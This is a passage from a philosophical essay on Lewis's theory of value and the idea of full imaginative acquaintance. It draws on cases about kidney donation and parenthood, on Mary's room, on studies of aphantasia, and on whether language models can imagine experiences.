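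All three are accurate, but the diary leaves out the artery and the diagram leaves out the daughter, so we might say that full acquaintance requires all of them. But Martin has to take them in some order, and he might feel differently if he had watched the film last. He also has to decide how much attention to give each part. If he gave each part of the story attention in proportion to how long it lasted, he would attend mostly to the other man's ten years of swimming and hardly at all to the operation. If he gave equal attention to each person involved, the donor's daughter would count for as much as the donor. Neither rule assumes that giving a kidney is good or bad. Many rules are neutral in this way, they may lead to different responses, and the facts about the operation do not determine which to use.

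The problem remains even when the facts are the same. A leaflet could say that one donor in five thousand dies or that 4,999 in five thousand survive. Each statement entails the other, but only the first makes Martin picture a funeral. Camp (2020), in *Economics of Imagination*, compares words and pictures using the story of Abraham's sacrifice of Isaac. Genesis recounts a three-day journey without describing Isaac's face, while a painter has to give him a face and choose one moment from the three days. It would be odd to ask which of them left something out, because any story or painting has to leave out a good deal.

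Lewis has a better reply to Velleman than Brandt does, because he asks Martin to imagine what it would be like if the possible value came about, rather than to look at representations. Sobel's rationale for idealising suggests that Martin should imagine this as the person living through it. That is a reason to prefer the diary to the diagram, and it does not assume that donating is good. It is also a reason to discount the film, because Martin would be unconscious during the operation and would not experience the gloved hand.

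This works fairly well when the question is whether to value being a donor oneself, but less well when it is whether to value living in a society where strangers give one another organs. Such a society contains donors, surgeons, people who recover and people who die on the waiting list, and imagining it from the inside could mean imagining it as any of them. Even in the easier case, the diary records what donating was like for one fairly cheerful woman. Another donor could have written an equally honest diary full of regret. Martin would have to imagine for himself what donating would be like for him, starting from one diary or the other.

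### What "vivid" could mean

Psychologists have long tried to measure the vividness of people's imagery, but *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model* lists the definition of vividness as one of three core questions that decades of research on visual imagery have left unanswered. Traditional definitions compare imagery with perception. This paper proposes instead that an image is more vivid the more similar it is to the person's internal model of the thing.

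Neither definition mentions value, so "vivid" can be defined without assuming what is valuable. But neither gives Lewis what he needs. An image that is very like perception can be an image of the wrong thing, or of an unimportant part of the right thing. And if vividness is closeness to an internal model, a man who thinks of lifelong solitude as a series of quiet Sundays imagines it very vividly when he pictures a quiet Sunday, because his image matches his mistaken model.

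We could also define a vivid representation as one that affects desire. Sidgwick's drinker, who foresees his headache without fore-feeling it, would then lack a vivid idea of the headache, which seems to be roughly what Sidgwick meant. But on this definition an effective advertisement for champagne is also vivid. If the drinker has to represent the pleasure and the headache with equal vividness, we need to know when their effects on his desires are equal, or at least in the right proportion. It is hard to see how we could know this without deciding how much each should matter to him.

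There is some evidence that the vividness of a presentation differs from the vividness of a person's imagination. *Beyond the Obvious*, by Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, reports four studies of whether vivid and salient information has more effect on the decisions of people with habitually vivid imagery. Vivid imagery rarely amplified the effect of such information and may even have weakened it. Perhaps strong imaginers can picture what a dull sentence describes, and so depend less on a vivid presentation. If so, Martin's responses to the diagram and the film might grow more alike as he got better at imagining. Presentation effects would then be partly due to poor acquaintance, and Lewis's condition would reduce them. However, the studies did not cover values, and a reduction in the effects would not show that they would disappear.

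### A novel that makes people egoists

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives a harder case than the kidney, because it is unclear whether the change of mind is an improvement at all. Suppose that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. You would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes. If ideal conditions include having read the novel, egoism may be right for you. If they exclude it, we need a reason other than error for leaving it out.

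He gives a similar example about machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good because the machines reward their brains so strongly, though the reward is no different in kind from that of travel or romantic love. This is especially awkward for a theory that appeals to acquaintance, since the users are the ones who know what the machines are like, and Mill's competent judges would therefore have to include them.

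We normally distinguish insight from manipulation by asking whether a method tends to lead people to the truth. We would criticise an orator who convinced an audience that two and two make five on these grounds. Lewis cannot use this test for values, for the reason Enoch illustrated with the watch. Carlsmith considers another test, which asks whether the method would have worked whatever its content. If a pattern of pixels could convince you of anything, you should distrust what it convinces you of. But this test would also count against people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have become attached to other towns if they had grown up there, and most of us would not call this brainwashing. The test also fails to catch manipulation that depends on its content. The novel may be an example, since it might convert people only because it is about selfishness and describes it so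 well.

Brandt's theory faces a similar charge. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that such tests are vulnerable to deconditioning, in which repeated exposure wears a desire away. Brandt had replied that his definition keeps "some touch with reality", because a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that the repetition would actually diminish it. Piper objects that what *would* happen is still hypothetical, so Brandt has drawn no distinction. This seems too quick, because we can distinguish what would happen from what is merely conceivable, even if neither has happened. A wine glass would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor, although it is conceivable that it would bounce. But Brandt's reply does not help with the desires that deconditioning would remove. If a man would stop loving opera after hearing the facts about it eight hundred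 times, we would be more inclined to blame the repetition than to call his love of opera irrational.

An adviser who had read every book would have read the best replies to the egoist novel as well as the novel itself, but Carlsmith thinks that requiring this much information leads to a very strange adviser. A fully informed version of him might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he imagines what this "galaxy Joe" would recommend. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says that this is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. He also tells Carlsmith that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien with no authority over Carlsmith. Carlsmith points out that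 we wouldn't ask a galaxy-sized descendant of a dog whether to put the dog down.

Galaxy Joe is not a problem for Lewis, who asks only for the fullest acquaintance possible for us. Carlsmith's novel is still a problem, because we could read it in a weekend. Lewis could reply that the novel is not about any particular value, so reading it is not part of becoming acquainted with one. That would be a good answer if the novel were a treatise. But it might simply show what a selfish life is like, and Joan's novel about a village was also supposed to show her what a life is like.

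### Accurate and stable responses

Many of these cases look more manageable if only accurate presentations count. The theorist can count a presentation as accurate only if it leaves people with true beliefs, including beliefs about what the experience would be like. The film misleads Martin if it leaves him believing that donors are in agony for months, even if every frame is genuine. We can check that belief against hospital records without having any view about whether donating is good. The same goes for a diary that makes him think all donors receive grateful cards.

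This standard is neutral and useful, but several presentations can meet it and still produce different responses. Martin may believe exactly the same things after reading the leaflet about deaths as after reading the leaflet about survivals, yet feel differently. The egoist novel may change only its readers' beliefs about what is worth caring about. If the theorist calls those beliefs false, she faces the triviality problem again.

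She could add that a response counts only if it is stable, meaning that it would be the same whichever accurate presentations the person had seen, and in whatever order. If Martin still wanted to want to donate after seeing the film last, and after reading the regretful diary, he would plausibly be responding to donating and not to the film-making. Similarly, someone who likes a house at sunset, with the owner playing the piano, should go back on a wet morning to see whether they still like it.

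It is hard to say which presentations the response must survive. If it must survive all of them, very little will be a value, because a sufficiently dull account of anything leaves people unmoved. A list of the surgical instruments used in an operation, for example, is accurate but dull. To exclude the list, the theorist has to say that it is not vivid enough, so the stability test relies on the word it was supposed to help define. She could instead require the response to survive *most* presentations, but there is no obvious way of counting them. We can invent as many as we like, and a hundred films of the operation from slightly different angles should not outweigh a diary.

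Order is also a deeper problem than it first appears, because what a person encounters early changes how he understands what comes later. In Carlsmith's example of how people really form values, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes friends among libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might eventually have read the same books and drawn very different lessons from them. Going back over everything may not undo this, since he would do so as the person the first order made him. If so, he could not establish stability under reordering by reading Seneca again.

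### Letting the valuer's own standards choose

Another reply is to let Martin decide how he should imagine the operation. He may think that squeamishness is a bad guide and that people should hear from donors before they make up their minds. If so, his ideal conditions include the diary, and he can ignore the queasiness the film caused. Someone who distrusts sentiment might give more weight to the diagram and the mortality figures. This reply fits Lewis's account of valuing, which already lets a person's desires about his own desires overrule those desires. Lewis could also say something like what Johnston says about disgust, but only on the grounds that Martin does not want to be governed by it.

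Carlsmith sees three problems with relying on a person's actual standards. Martin's views about how to make up his mind may conflict with one another as much as his views about kidneys do. It is also unclear why these views should have authority over all his other attitudes, since they are attitudes too. Finally, he could not be wrong about how to make up his mind. For example, a man who refuses on principle to imagine anyone else's pain would meet his own ideal conditions, and his low opinion of compassion would be correct for him.

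Saying that this man would drop his principle if he were better informed means using his *idealised* standards to choose the ideal conditions, and we then need to know how to idealise those standards. We could instead require conditions that a person would approve of once he was in them. Carlsmith replies that "self-ratification is too cheap", since the readers of the egoist novel all approve of having read it. Thorough enough brainwashing would also meet this requirement.

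A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests changing a person in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. Martin as he is now would approve of being better informed and less tired. The resulting Martin could then decide whether to read the diary, and so on. This is much safer than jumping straight to any state that the person in it would approve of, because every change has to satisfy somebody who has not yet undergone it. A slow slide into egoism is still possible, since each chapter of the novel could leave the reader just willing enough to begin the next. The commenter offers the procedure as a heuristic, not a definition, and accepts that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgements.

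James Lenman would probably not regard this as a defeat. On his view, we usually desire particular things because they are valuable, but ultimately they are valuable because "we (at our best) desire them". What counts as our best depends on the whole web of ideals we already have, which we cannot assess from a neutral point outside it. Martin can criticise his disgust because he cares about other people, and he can later examine how much he cares about them in the light of something else. This is a plausible description of how people think. But "at our best" is evaluative, so a theorist who relies on it has given up the reduction much as Johnston did, though he need not agree with Johnston about where reasons come from.

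### Accepting that some questions have no answer

A reductive theorist can also accept that "full imaginative acquaintance" is vague and that some questions about value therefore have no answer. She might say that giving a kidney is definitely a value for Martin if he would desire to desire it after every acceptable way of imagining it fully, and definitely not a value for him if he would not desire to desire it after any of them. If he would after some but not others, there is no fact of the matter. She can leave it vague which ways are acceptable, just as it is vague who counts as bald.

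The theory would still have some implications about what is valuable. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things, and he thinks it would be a mistake for him to do so. The man who pictured solitude as quiet Sundays could also still be wrong to value it.

This kind of indeterminacy is harder to manage than disagreement between people. When Joan and her brother respond differently, Egan can say that each self-ascribes a disposition the other may lack. But if Martin's response depends on whether he saw the film before the diary, he does not clearly have one disposition to self-ascribe, because he is disposed to value donating after one sequence and not to value it after another. We could relativise value to sequences as well as to people, but nobody who asks whether donating is valuable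 wants an answer that depends on the order of the film and the diary.

How much this matters depends on how often people's responses would vary after they had done their best to imagine something. The philosophical examples show only that such variation is possible. If it is common, Lewis's theory will not answer many of the questions that lead people to examine their values. Carlsmith thinks that at this point a person has to choose what to value, and that no hypothetical version of himself can do it for him. Martin might look at everything the hospital gave him, find that he is still torn, and decide to become someone who would give the kidney. On Lewis's theory, neither this decision nor the opposite one would be mistaken.

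## What imaginative acquaintance consists of, and whether it requires experience

Martin has never given anyone a kidney. He knew from the leaflet that some donors die, but now that he has read the diary, he can imagine being sore and cross and unable to pick up a child. Lewis's condition depends on this difference, but Martin may have gained a skill, a kind of contact with the experience, or just more facts about it, and "imaginative acquaintance" could refer to any of these. If only people who have been through the experience can have imaginative acquaintance with it, Martin does not have it, however clearly he thinks he can picture the weeks after the operation.

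Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of knowledge in response to a thought experiment about the mind. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour while spending her whole life in a black and white room. When she comes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Most of his opponents agree that Mary learns something but disagree with him about what. Their accounts concern knowledge of experiences rather than value, so we have to infer what they imply for Lewis's condition.

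### A skill, a contact or a fact

Lewis, one of these opponents, argues in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, but learns no new fact. An earlier version of this "ability hypothesis", in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), lists slightly different abilities, including the ability to "predict one's behavior by means of imaginative experiments". For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread, can easily tell whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

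Lewis compares us to a device with two functions, like a clock radio. It can store information and reason with it, and it can make a template of any pattern it is exposed to, which it uses to recognise that pattern later. There is no reason to expect the device to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability rather than information, or at most, Lewis adds, it lacks information "in usable form".

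The ability hypothesis fits Lewis's later theory of value well, although the postscript is not about value. On this view, Joan is imaginatively acquainted with village life if she can imagine it accurately and is doing so at some length. Working out whether one would take a second helping is close to Lewis's canonical method, except that Joan has to find out what she desires to desire. Abilities also come in degrees, which would explain why acquaintance does.

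Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, adds two clarifications. First, the person must be able to imagine *accurately*. In Cath's example, Eric, an American, imagines that Vegemite is sweet and tastes of liquorice because his Australian friends have lied to him about it. Second, being able to imagine *that* something is so isn't enough. Before trying goody gumdrops, a New Zealand ice cream, you can imagine that it tastes a bit like bubble gum, which philosophers call propositional imagining, but after trying it you can imagine the taste itself, which they call experiential imagining. Lewis presumably requires experiential imagining, at least where a value depends on what something feels like, because the man who values solitude can easily imagine *that* he is ill with nobody in the next room.

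According to Cath, few philosophers accept the ability hypothesis today. Raymont (1999), for example, defends Jackson in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* and denies that any set of abilities amounts to knowing what an experience is like. Earl Conee defends a rival, the acquaintance hypothesis, and holds that knowing the experience of seeing red consists in having it and being directly aware of it, much as one might say that you know Norwich only if you have been there.

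If Lewis's condition required acquaintance in Conee's sense, it would be very hard to meet. Martin could be acquainted with recovering from surgery only while he was recovering, and the phrase "imaginative acquaintance" would be close to a contradiction. The condition would revert to Mill's requirement that judges have tried both pleasures. But Conee allows that Lewis's abilities may preserve the knowledge after the experience ends, and Cath describes each ability as a way of becoming reacquainted with the experience. On this milder version, former donors could meet the condition by imagining, but Martin could not, because he has never had the experience.

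On the third account, which Cath calls intellectualism, Mary learns a truth, roughly of the form "this is how it feels to see red". Defenders have to explain why she could not have learned it from a book, and they often say she must know it in a special, phenomenal way. Some think knowing it this way requires having had the experience, while others think it requires only the abilities Lewis listed.

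This account would make Lewis's condition look much like a requirement of full information. Without the special way of knowing, the man who can cite the figures about lonely hermits would already come close to meeting the condition. The special way of knowing distinguishes someone who has thought through a hermit's life from this man, but then the condition depends mostly on that way of knowing, which sounds rather like having information in usable form.

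Lewis would not have welcomed a special class of facts about how experiences feel, because he thought their existence would defeat materialism. But Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that Lewis uses "information" in a special sense. In the postscript, having information means being able to rule out possibilities that had been open. So perhaps Lewis could have agreed that Mary comes to know, in an everyday sense, that red looks like *this*, as long as knowing it doesn't rule out any possibilities.

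Cath also suggests that the three accounts need not compete. Following Daniel Stoljar, he says that "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can mean either that she knows the answer to a question or that she knows the experience itself. Intellectualism suits the first meaning, and either of the other accounts might suit the second. Lewis's theory of value seems to need the second, since Joan is supposed to respond to the way of life rather than to an answer about it.

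### Becoming a parent

On all these accounts, having an experience is the normal way to find out what it is like. Lewis called it the best and perhaps the only way, though he allowed for odd exceptions such as artificially produced traces of the experience. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, explains how L. A. Paul developed this idea into an argument about major decisions.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something that you could not have learned without it. Her model is a version of Mary who has no special scientific knowledge and has never seen colour. Imagination draws on past experience, and this Mary has none from which to imagine red. Paul argues that people who have never had a child are in the same position. Gestating a child, producing it and becoming attached to it is a new kind of experience, so they cannot learn what it is like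 from books, parents, or nieces and nephews, or by imagining it. It is also likely to be *personally* transformative, meaning that it can change a person's core preferences. Paul therefore asks how anyone could choose to become a parent both rationally and authentically.

Helen has no children, but she once looked after her baby nephew for a fortnight, so she knows what it is like to be up with a baby at five in the morning and how long it takes to leave the house with one. On Paul's view, she still does not know what it would be like to love a child of her own. She can imagine being exhausted, with a baby strapped to her chest. Kind compares this to Thomas Nagel's attempt to imagine being a bat. Nagel pictured having webbed arms and eating insects, and learned at most what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does.

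### How far practice can take a person

Kind thinks Paul underestimates imagination. Someone who has hiked other trails in the Californian desert and seen pictures of an oasis can work out what hiking to a particular oasis would be like by adding to and subtracting from what she remembers. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. Paul can accept it for hikes, because a new trail is not a new *kind* of experience. But Kind argues that it is hard to say what makes a kind of experience new. People who have climbed Everest say that it changed their lives and that nobody can fully understand it in advance. Yet an experienced climber may already know high mountains, danger, exhaustion and oxygen masks. If climbing Everest is still its own kind of experience, then tasting a particular strawberry apparently is too.

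Helen has loved her parents, her sister, several friends and a dog. These loves differ from one another, and Kind sees no reason to think it impossible to imagine parental love by starting from them. Some people can't do it, but imagining is a skill, and most of us hardly practise using it this way. Kind admits that she made little effort before becoming a parent. Her son tried a trick serve at table tennis hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before he could manage it about one time in three, whereas people may give up on imagining parental love after a minute. She suggests breaking the experience into parts and building up from those one can imagine.

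Kind's examples of skilled imaginers are impressive but not very close to Helen's case. Nikola Tesla designed machines in his head, and Temple Grandin tested cattle-handling equipment in hers, with different breeds and in different weather. Both could then build their designs and see whether they worked. They were also mainly predicting how equipment and animals would behave, although Grandin tried to take a cow's point of view. Helen has to predict a feeling, and she can check her prediction only by having a child. Kind reports that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before becoming parents, and all said they had got it more or less right. This is some evidence that such imagining can succeed, but they were judging from memory, after the experience had given them a much better idea of what they should have imagined.

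Kind is more cautious about Mary. A trained musician can read an unfamiliar chord from a score and hear it in her head, because she knows the notes that make it up. Paul Churchland has suggested that colour experiences might also have parts that we have not yet learned to notice, in which case Mary might be able to build up to imagining red. Kind grants that this may be impossible, but replies that if only cases like Mary's are beyond imagination, few of our important decisions involve experiences we cannot imagine.

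That seems right about many decisions. For parenthood, the disagreement depends partly on how much accuracy one demands. Kind says she does not know whether someone who successfully imagines a new kind of love produces exactly that feeling in herself, and many people find it implausible that she would. Helen might imagine parenthood accurately enough to plan her thirties sensibly without coming very close to the fullest possible acquaintance with it.

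### Who can run Lewis's test

If Paul is right, Helen cannot properly apply Lewis's canonical test to parenthood. She can imagine the nights and the school run and notice how she responds, but what she imagines will leave out much of what she is supposed to respond to. The same would be true of a man deciding whether to join the army. Lewis's method would therefore be least useful for some of the choices that most often lead people to ask what is valuable.

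Lewis's definition could still be true, but it would matter more whose limits determine the fullest possible acquaintance. If Helen's own limits determine it, her inexperience could never make her wrong about parenthood, which most parents would find hard to believe. If human limits determine it, the test is how she would respond if she could imagine as much as parents can.

The second reading is more plausible, but it brings back Ruth's problem of having to change in order to imagine the thing well. On Paul's view, the experience that would enable Helen to imagine parental love might also give her new core preferences. A mother who cannot imagine wishing that she did not want her children may understand parenthood very well, or she may simply love her children, and her answer is the same in both cases. To the extent that Kind's argument succeeds, it lets Lewis avoid this problem, because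 someone who came to imagine parental love by scaffolding would not have acquired a child to be attached to. But it also raises the standard for full acquaintance. If months of practice would take an ordinary person further, hardly anybody who has rejected or embraced parenthood has come near the fullest acquaintance possible for human beings.

Having had an experience does not guarantee that one can run the test on it either. Cath quotes the philosopher Barbara Montero, who remembers that her labour pains hurt but says "I can't remember what they felt like". If she is right that some knowledge of what an experience felt like fades, a woman deciding whether to have a second child could be poorly acquainted with something she has already been through.

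### Imagining without pictures

Much of what Joan imagined about the village was visual, such as the parcel and the closed curtains, but she may not have needed to see any of it in her mind's eye. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, distinguish object imagery, which represents shapes and colours, from spatial imagery, which represents layout and movement, and report that people can be good at one without being good at the other. Imagery can also be of sounds, smells, tastes, touch and bodily movement, and some frameworks include emotional imagery. People without any mental imagery can still draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

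Joan could represent a good deal of her wet Tuesday in the same way. She needs to grasp that a neighbour will be standing between the car and the door, that she will be tired, and that ignoring him would be rude, but she doesn't have to picture any of this. Without some kind of experiential imagining, it would be harder for her to represent how unwelcome his conversation would feel, but that imagining need not involve a picture either.

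Many of the things Lewis calls values are not experiences. A woman who wonders whether it is valuable for courts to treat poor tenants fairly has to imagine which evictions would fail, what landlords would stop trying and who would sleep better. There is no single experience of fair courts for her to know first-hand. She may need some idea of what it is like to fear losing a home, but much of what she needs is an orderly grasp of causes and consequences, which she could have without ever having been to court. So lack of experience seems to limit Lewis's method most where the value of something depends on what it is like to experience it.

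It would still be a problem if people without imagery could not respond properly to what they thought about. About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*. They cannot form conscious visual images at will, and often lack imagery in other senses too. They see, hear and feel like anyone else, and some have involuntary images, such as in dreams. They are a test case for Lewis because they have had the experiences but cannot bring them back as images.

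Cases of aphantasia also raise a difficulty for the ability hypothesis, on which remembering, imagining and recognising go together. A woman with aphantasia recognises red at once. Her memories may be less detailed than other people's, since *Missing images*, a review of autobiographical memory, reports that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their past, including details of time, place and emotion as well as visual ones. If imagining red means producing an image of it, she can't imagine it. It would be strange to infer that she doesn't know what red looks like, so a defender of the hypothesis has to say either that one can imagine red without an image or that having only some of the abilities is enough for knowing what red looks like. Cath thinks there is a good sense in which the ability to imagine is the most important of the three, which makes the second reply harder to defend.

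### Frightening stories and real shocks

The best-known study of aphantasia and emotion is *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion* (Wicken, Keogh and Pearson 2021). It compared people whose aphantasia had been confirmed by several methods with people from the general population. Participants read frightening stories and imagined the events while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when fear makes people sweat. It rose in the comparison group but stayed flat in the participants with aphantasia. The groups did not show this difference in a second experiment, where they looked at frightening pictures. Wicken and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia do not have weaker emotions in general, and that imagery amplifies the emotional effect of thoughts.

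A blog post about an earlier version of the paper, *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia* (2020), points out that the participants with aphantasia were also older, averaging 33.7 years against 23.0 for the others. This age gap would not easily explain why the groups responded differently to stories but not to pictures. The post also recommends collecting participants' own ratings of what they felt, which matters more here because a person can be afraid without sweating much.

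*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports similar contrasts. People with aphantasia are less engaged by stories and feel less sympathy for the characters. People with stronger imagery tend to feel more empathy when they read descriptions, but not when they see pictures. However, people with aphantasia also seem to feel less when listening to music. If so, the difference is not limited to things they have to imagine, since they actually hear the music.

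A later experiment complicates the result further. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) asked whether people without mental images could lose a fear by imagining its object. They tested 30 people with aphantasia and 75 without. Each participant saw a Christmas bauble and a banana box, one of which always came with an electric shock. After an hour's break, an audio cue prompted them to imagine each object ten times, with no shocks. Of those without aphantasia, 31 did this while looking at a bright white screen meant to disrupt their images.

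Participants' skin responded more strongly when they thought of the object that had come with shocks than when they thought of the other one, and the difference faded with repetition. This pattern did not differ significantly between the groups. People with aphantasia produced a detectable skin response on nearly seven of the ten occasions when they thought about the shock object. But they reported much less fear, averaging about 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 26 for the group with the bright screen and 30 for the others.

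Wicken and colleagues found a weaker bodily response to imagined danger in people with aphantasia, whereas Monzel and colleagues found a normal bodily response and less reported fear. The two results are compatible because the tasks were very different. Participants in the second study had already seen the bauble and felt the shocks before they had to think of it, so merely thinking of it could set off a response they had already learned. A frightening story has to produce fear using only words about events the reader has never experienced. Lewis's method is more like the story, since people mostly use it on options they have not yet tried.

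The second study had some weaknesses. The researchers had planned to exclude participants who did not learn the fear well enough or did not follow instructions, but this would have left only 58 people, so they kept everyone. In the smaller group, the pattern of skin responses was the same, but the difference in reported fear between people with aphantasia and those who looked at the bright screen was no longer significant. The bright screen also may not have suppressed imagery, because the people looking at it rated their images about as vivid as the other people without aphantasia did. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a person who normally has images temporarily loses them.

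People with aphantasia also reported less fear throughout the experiment, even in the first part, when they could see the objects and were receiving real shocks. A lack of mental imagery can hardly explain that directly. Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may notice their bodily arousal less, as happens in alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. If so, some of the emotional differences between people with and without aphantasia might come from how they attend to their feelings rather than from a failure to imagine the situation.

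When people with aphantasia read, the relevant thing they lack may also be simulation rather than images. Reading about an action normally produces some activity in the motor system, as though the reader were preparing to do it. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes earlier work that found no sign of this activity in people with aphantasia as they read sentences such as one about pulling a hair off one's arm. Their calm during frightening stories might reflect a lack of this kind of simulation, which need not be conscious. Yet they report no difficulty understanding what they read.

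### From fear to valuing

These studies make it fairly likely that imagery strengthens some emotional responses to descriptions. If Lewis's test depends on being moved, a person with aphantasia may therefore have difficulty carrying it out by reading novels about villages. But neither experiment measured desires or desires to desire, and it is not clear how closely these follow fear. Someone who reads about a famine without sweating may still want to help, and may wish her desire to help were stronger.

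A weaker emotional response might even be an advantage. A man who watched Martin's film of the operation, understood everything in it and felt calm might be better placed than Martin to see what he wanted to want. But calm can also be the problem, as it was for Sidgwick's drinker when he thought about his hangover. To decide which case a person with aphantasia resembles, we would need to know whether her attitude changes when she experiences the thing itself.

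If people with aphantasia respond normally to what they see, as the result about pictures suggests, a version of Joan with aphantasia could spend a month in a village instead of imagining it. On Sobel's rationale, that would work just as well. Helen doesn't have this option, because she can't have a child for a month.

A study could test valuing more directly by asking people with and without aphantasia, before a large change such as moving to the country, whether they wanted it and whether they wanted to want it. The study would ask them again a year or two later. If the answers of people with aphantasia changed no more than everyone else's, mental images would not be necessary for the kind of acquaintance that Lewis's theory needs. If their answers changed more, we would still have to find out whether the cause was the lack of images or the lack of something that usually comes with them,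 such as noticing what one feels.

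## Whether an artificial system could be imaginatively acquainted with anything

People with aphantasia have at least seen and felt the things they cannot picture. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. If Joan asks one to imagine living among neighbours who know her, it may describe a wet Tuesday there more convincingly than she could. Stuart, in *Can AI imagine?*, describes three reactions to his question: "Yes, obviously", "of course it can't" and "Who cares?" Lewis's condition narrows the question to whether a model could grasp what village life would be like by imagining it. For its response to count as valuing, the model would also have to desire to desire village life.

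### Nothing to build with

The case against an artificial system being imaginatively acquainted with anything starts from how people imagine. Kind's hiker adjusts hikes she remembers, and Helen can draw on her love for her sister and her dog. Kind uses such examples to show how far imagination can reach, but both women start from experiences of their own. A model that has never experienced anything has no remembered hike to adjust. It has only sentences about hikes, which puts it in the position of Mary, who had read a great deal about colour but never seen it.

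Mary is better off than the model, because she has seen grey, been hungry and burned her tongue, and lacks only one kind of experience. Descriptions of experiences often work by comparison. If someone has tasted bubble gum, she learns something from reading that goody gumdrops tastes a bit like it. If she hasn't, she can look up what bubble gum tastes like, but eventually the comparison has to be with something she has tasted.

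This argument assumes that the model has had no experiences, which not everyone accepts. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call it a live question whether some artificial agents are conscious. They suggest that some agents with a shared memory may already meet the condition set by one theory, on which a mental state is conscious when a range of other processes in the system have access to it. But experiences of the wrong kind would do little to help a model imagine village life. If processing a paragraph about rain feels like anything, it need not feel like standing in the rain. Imagining village life from such experiences might be harder for the model than imagining a bat's experience was for Nagel.

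The case against also depends on the premise that nobody can imagine an experience without having had it. Philosophers usually qualify this. Cath adds "at least in normal circumstances", and Lewis allowed that the traces an experience leaves could be produced artificially. If a surgeon gave Mary the traces that seeing tomatoes leaves in other people's brains, she could presumably imagine red before leaving her room. On Lewis's view, then, experience is the usual cause of the ability to imagine, not part of it, and whether training on text could also cause it is an empirical question. Conee's acquaintance hypothesis is stricter, because it makes having an experience part of knowing it. On that hypothesis, no amount of text would be enough unless the training itself involved the right experiences.

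### Acquaintance as something a system can do

The case for machine acquaintance combines the ability hypothesis with functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. Lewis held a view of this kind. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", to which he later added his postscript about abilities, he describes a Martian with a hydraulic mind. Pinching the Martian inflates small cavities in his feet, and he groans and wants the pinching to stop. Lewis thinks the Martian is in pain, although he has nothing like a human nerve.

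Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini outline the method behind this verdict. Lewis collects the platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that people in pain try to get rid of it, and replaces the names of mental states with variables. The mental states are whatever states make the resulting sentences true. The platitudes don't mention neurons, so something made of silicon could in principle satisfy them.

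Applied to acquaintance, the argument goes roughly like this. Being imaginatively acquainted with village life consists in having and using certain abilities. Whether a system has an ability depends on what it can do, not on its material or history. So a system that could do everything an acquainted person can do would be acquainted with village life too.

This is a good argument against the view that only brains can imagine. But Joan can do more than write about the village. Cath describes imagining an experience as in some sense making it present to one's mind again. A functionalist can accept that description and explain it in terms of roles. When Joan imagines being tired, she is in a state that does some of what tiredness does, such as making a conversation at the car door seem unwelcome. A model would need an internal state with a similar role. If it has none, functionalism gives us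 no reason to think it can imagine being tired, just as a Martian whose feet never inflated would not be in pain.

Psychofunctionalists set a higher standard than some other functionalists. They take the relevant roles from the science of human cognition, so a system that worked very differently from a brain might fail however well it performed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that critics call this chauvinistic. Lewis largely avoids the charge because he took the roles from platitudes.

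### Which abilities text prediction could supply

The abilities on Lewis's lists include recognising an experience, remembering it, imagining it, and predicting one's own behaviour by means of imaginative experiments.

A model can recognise *descriptions* of an experience very well. A good model will identify grief in a widower's letter that mentions only that he still buys two chops. But Lewis meant recognising the experience when one has it again, and a model that takes in only text may never have it. A model that also takes in images comes closer because it can pick out the ripe tomatoes in a photograph, although a spectrometer can do this too.

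Predicting text seems unable to give a system a memory of an experience it never had. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Such an agent can retrieve a sentence about a party it attended, but this resembles Joan reading about a party in an old diary and recalling nothing about it. Lewis's way of predicting one's own behaviour requires the ability to imagine. A model may also predict what *people* would eat, but that would only simulate imaginative acquaintance.

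Supporters of the ability hypothesis disagree about how many of these abilities are necessary. According to *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, Lewis and Laurence Nemirow require all three of remembering, imagining and recognising, whereas D. H. Mellor thinks that being able to imagine the experience is enough. On Lewis's view, a model trained on text probably fails because it has nothing to remember, but on Mellor's the answer depends only on whether the model can imagine the experience.

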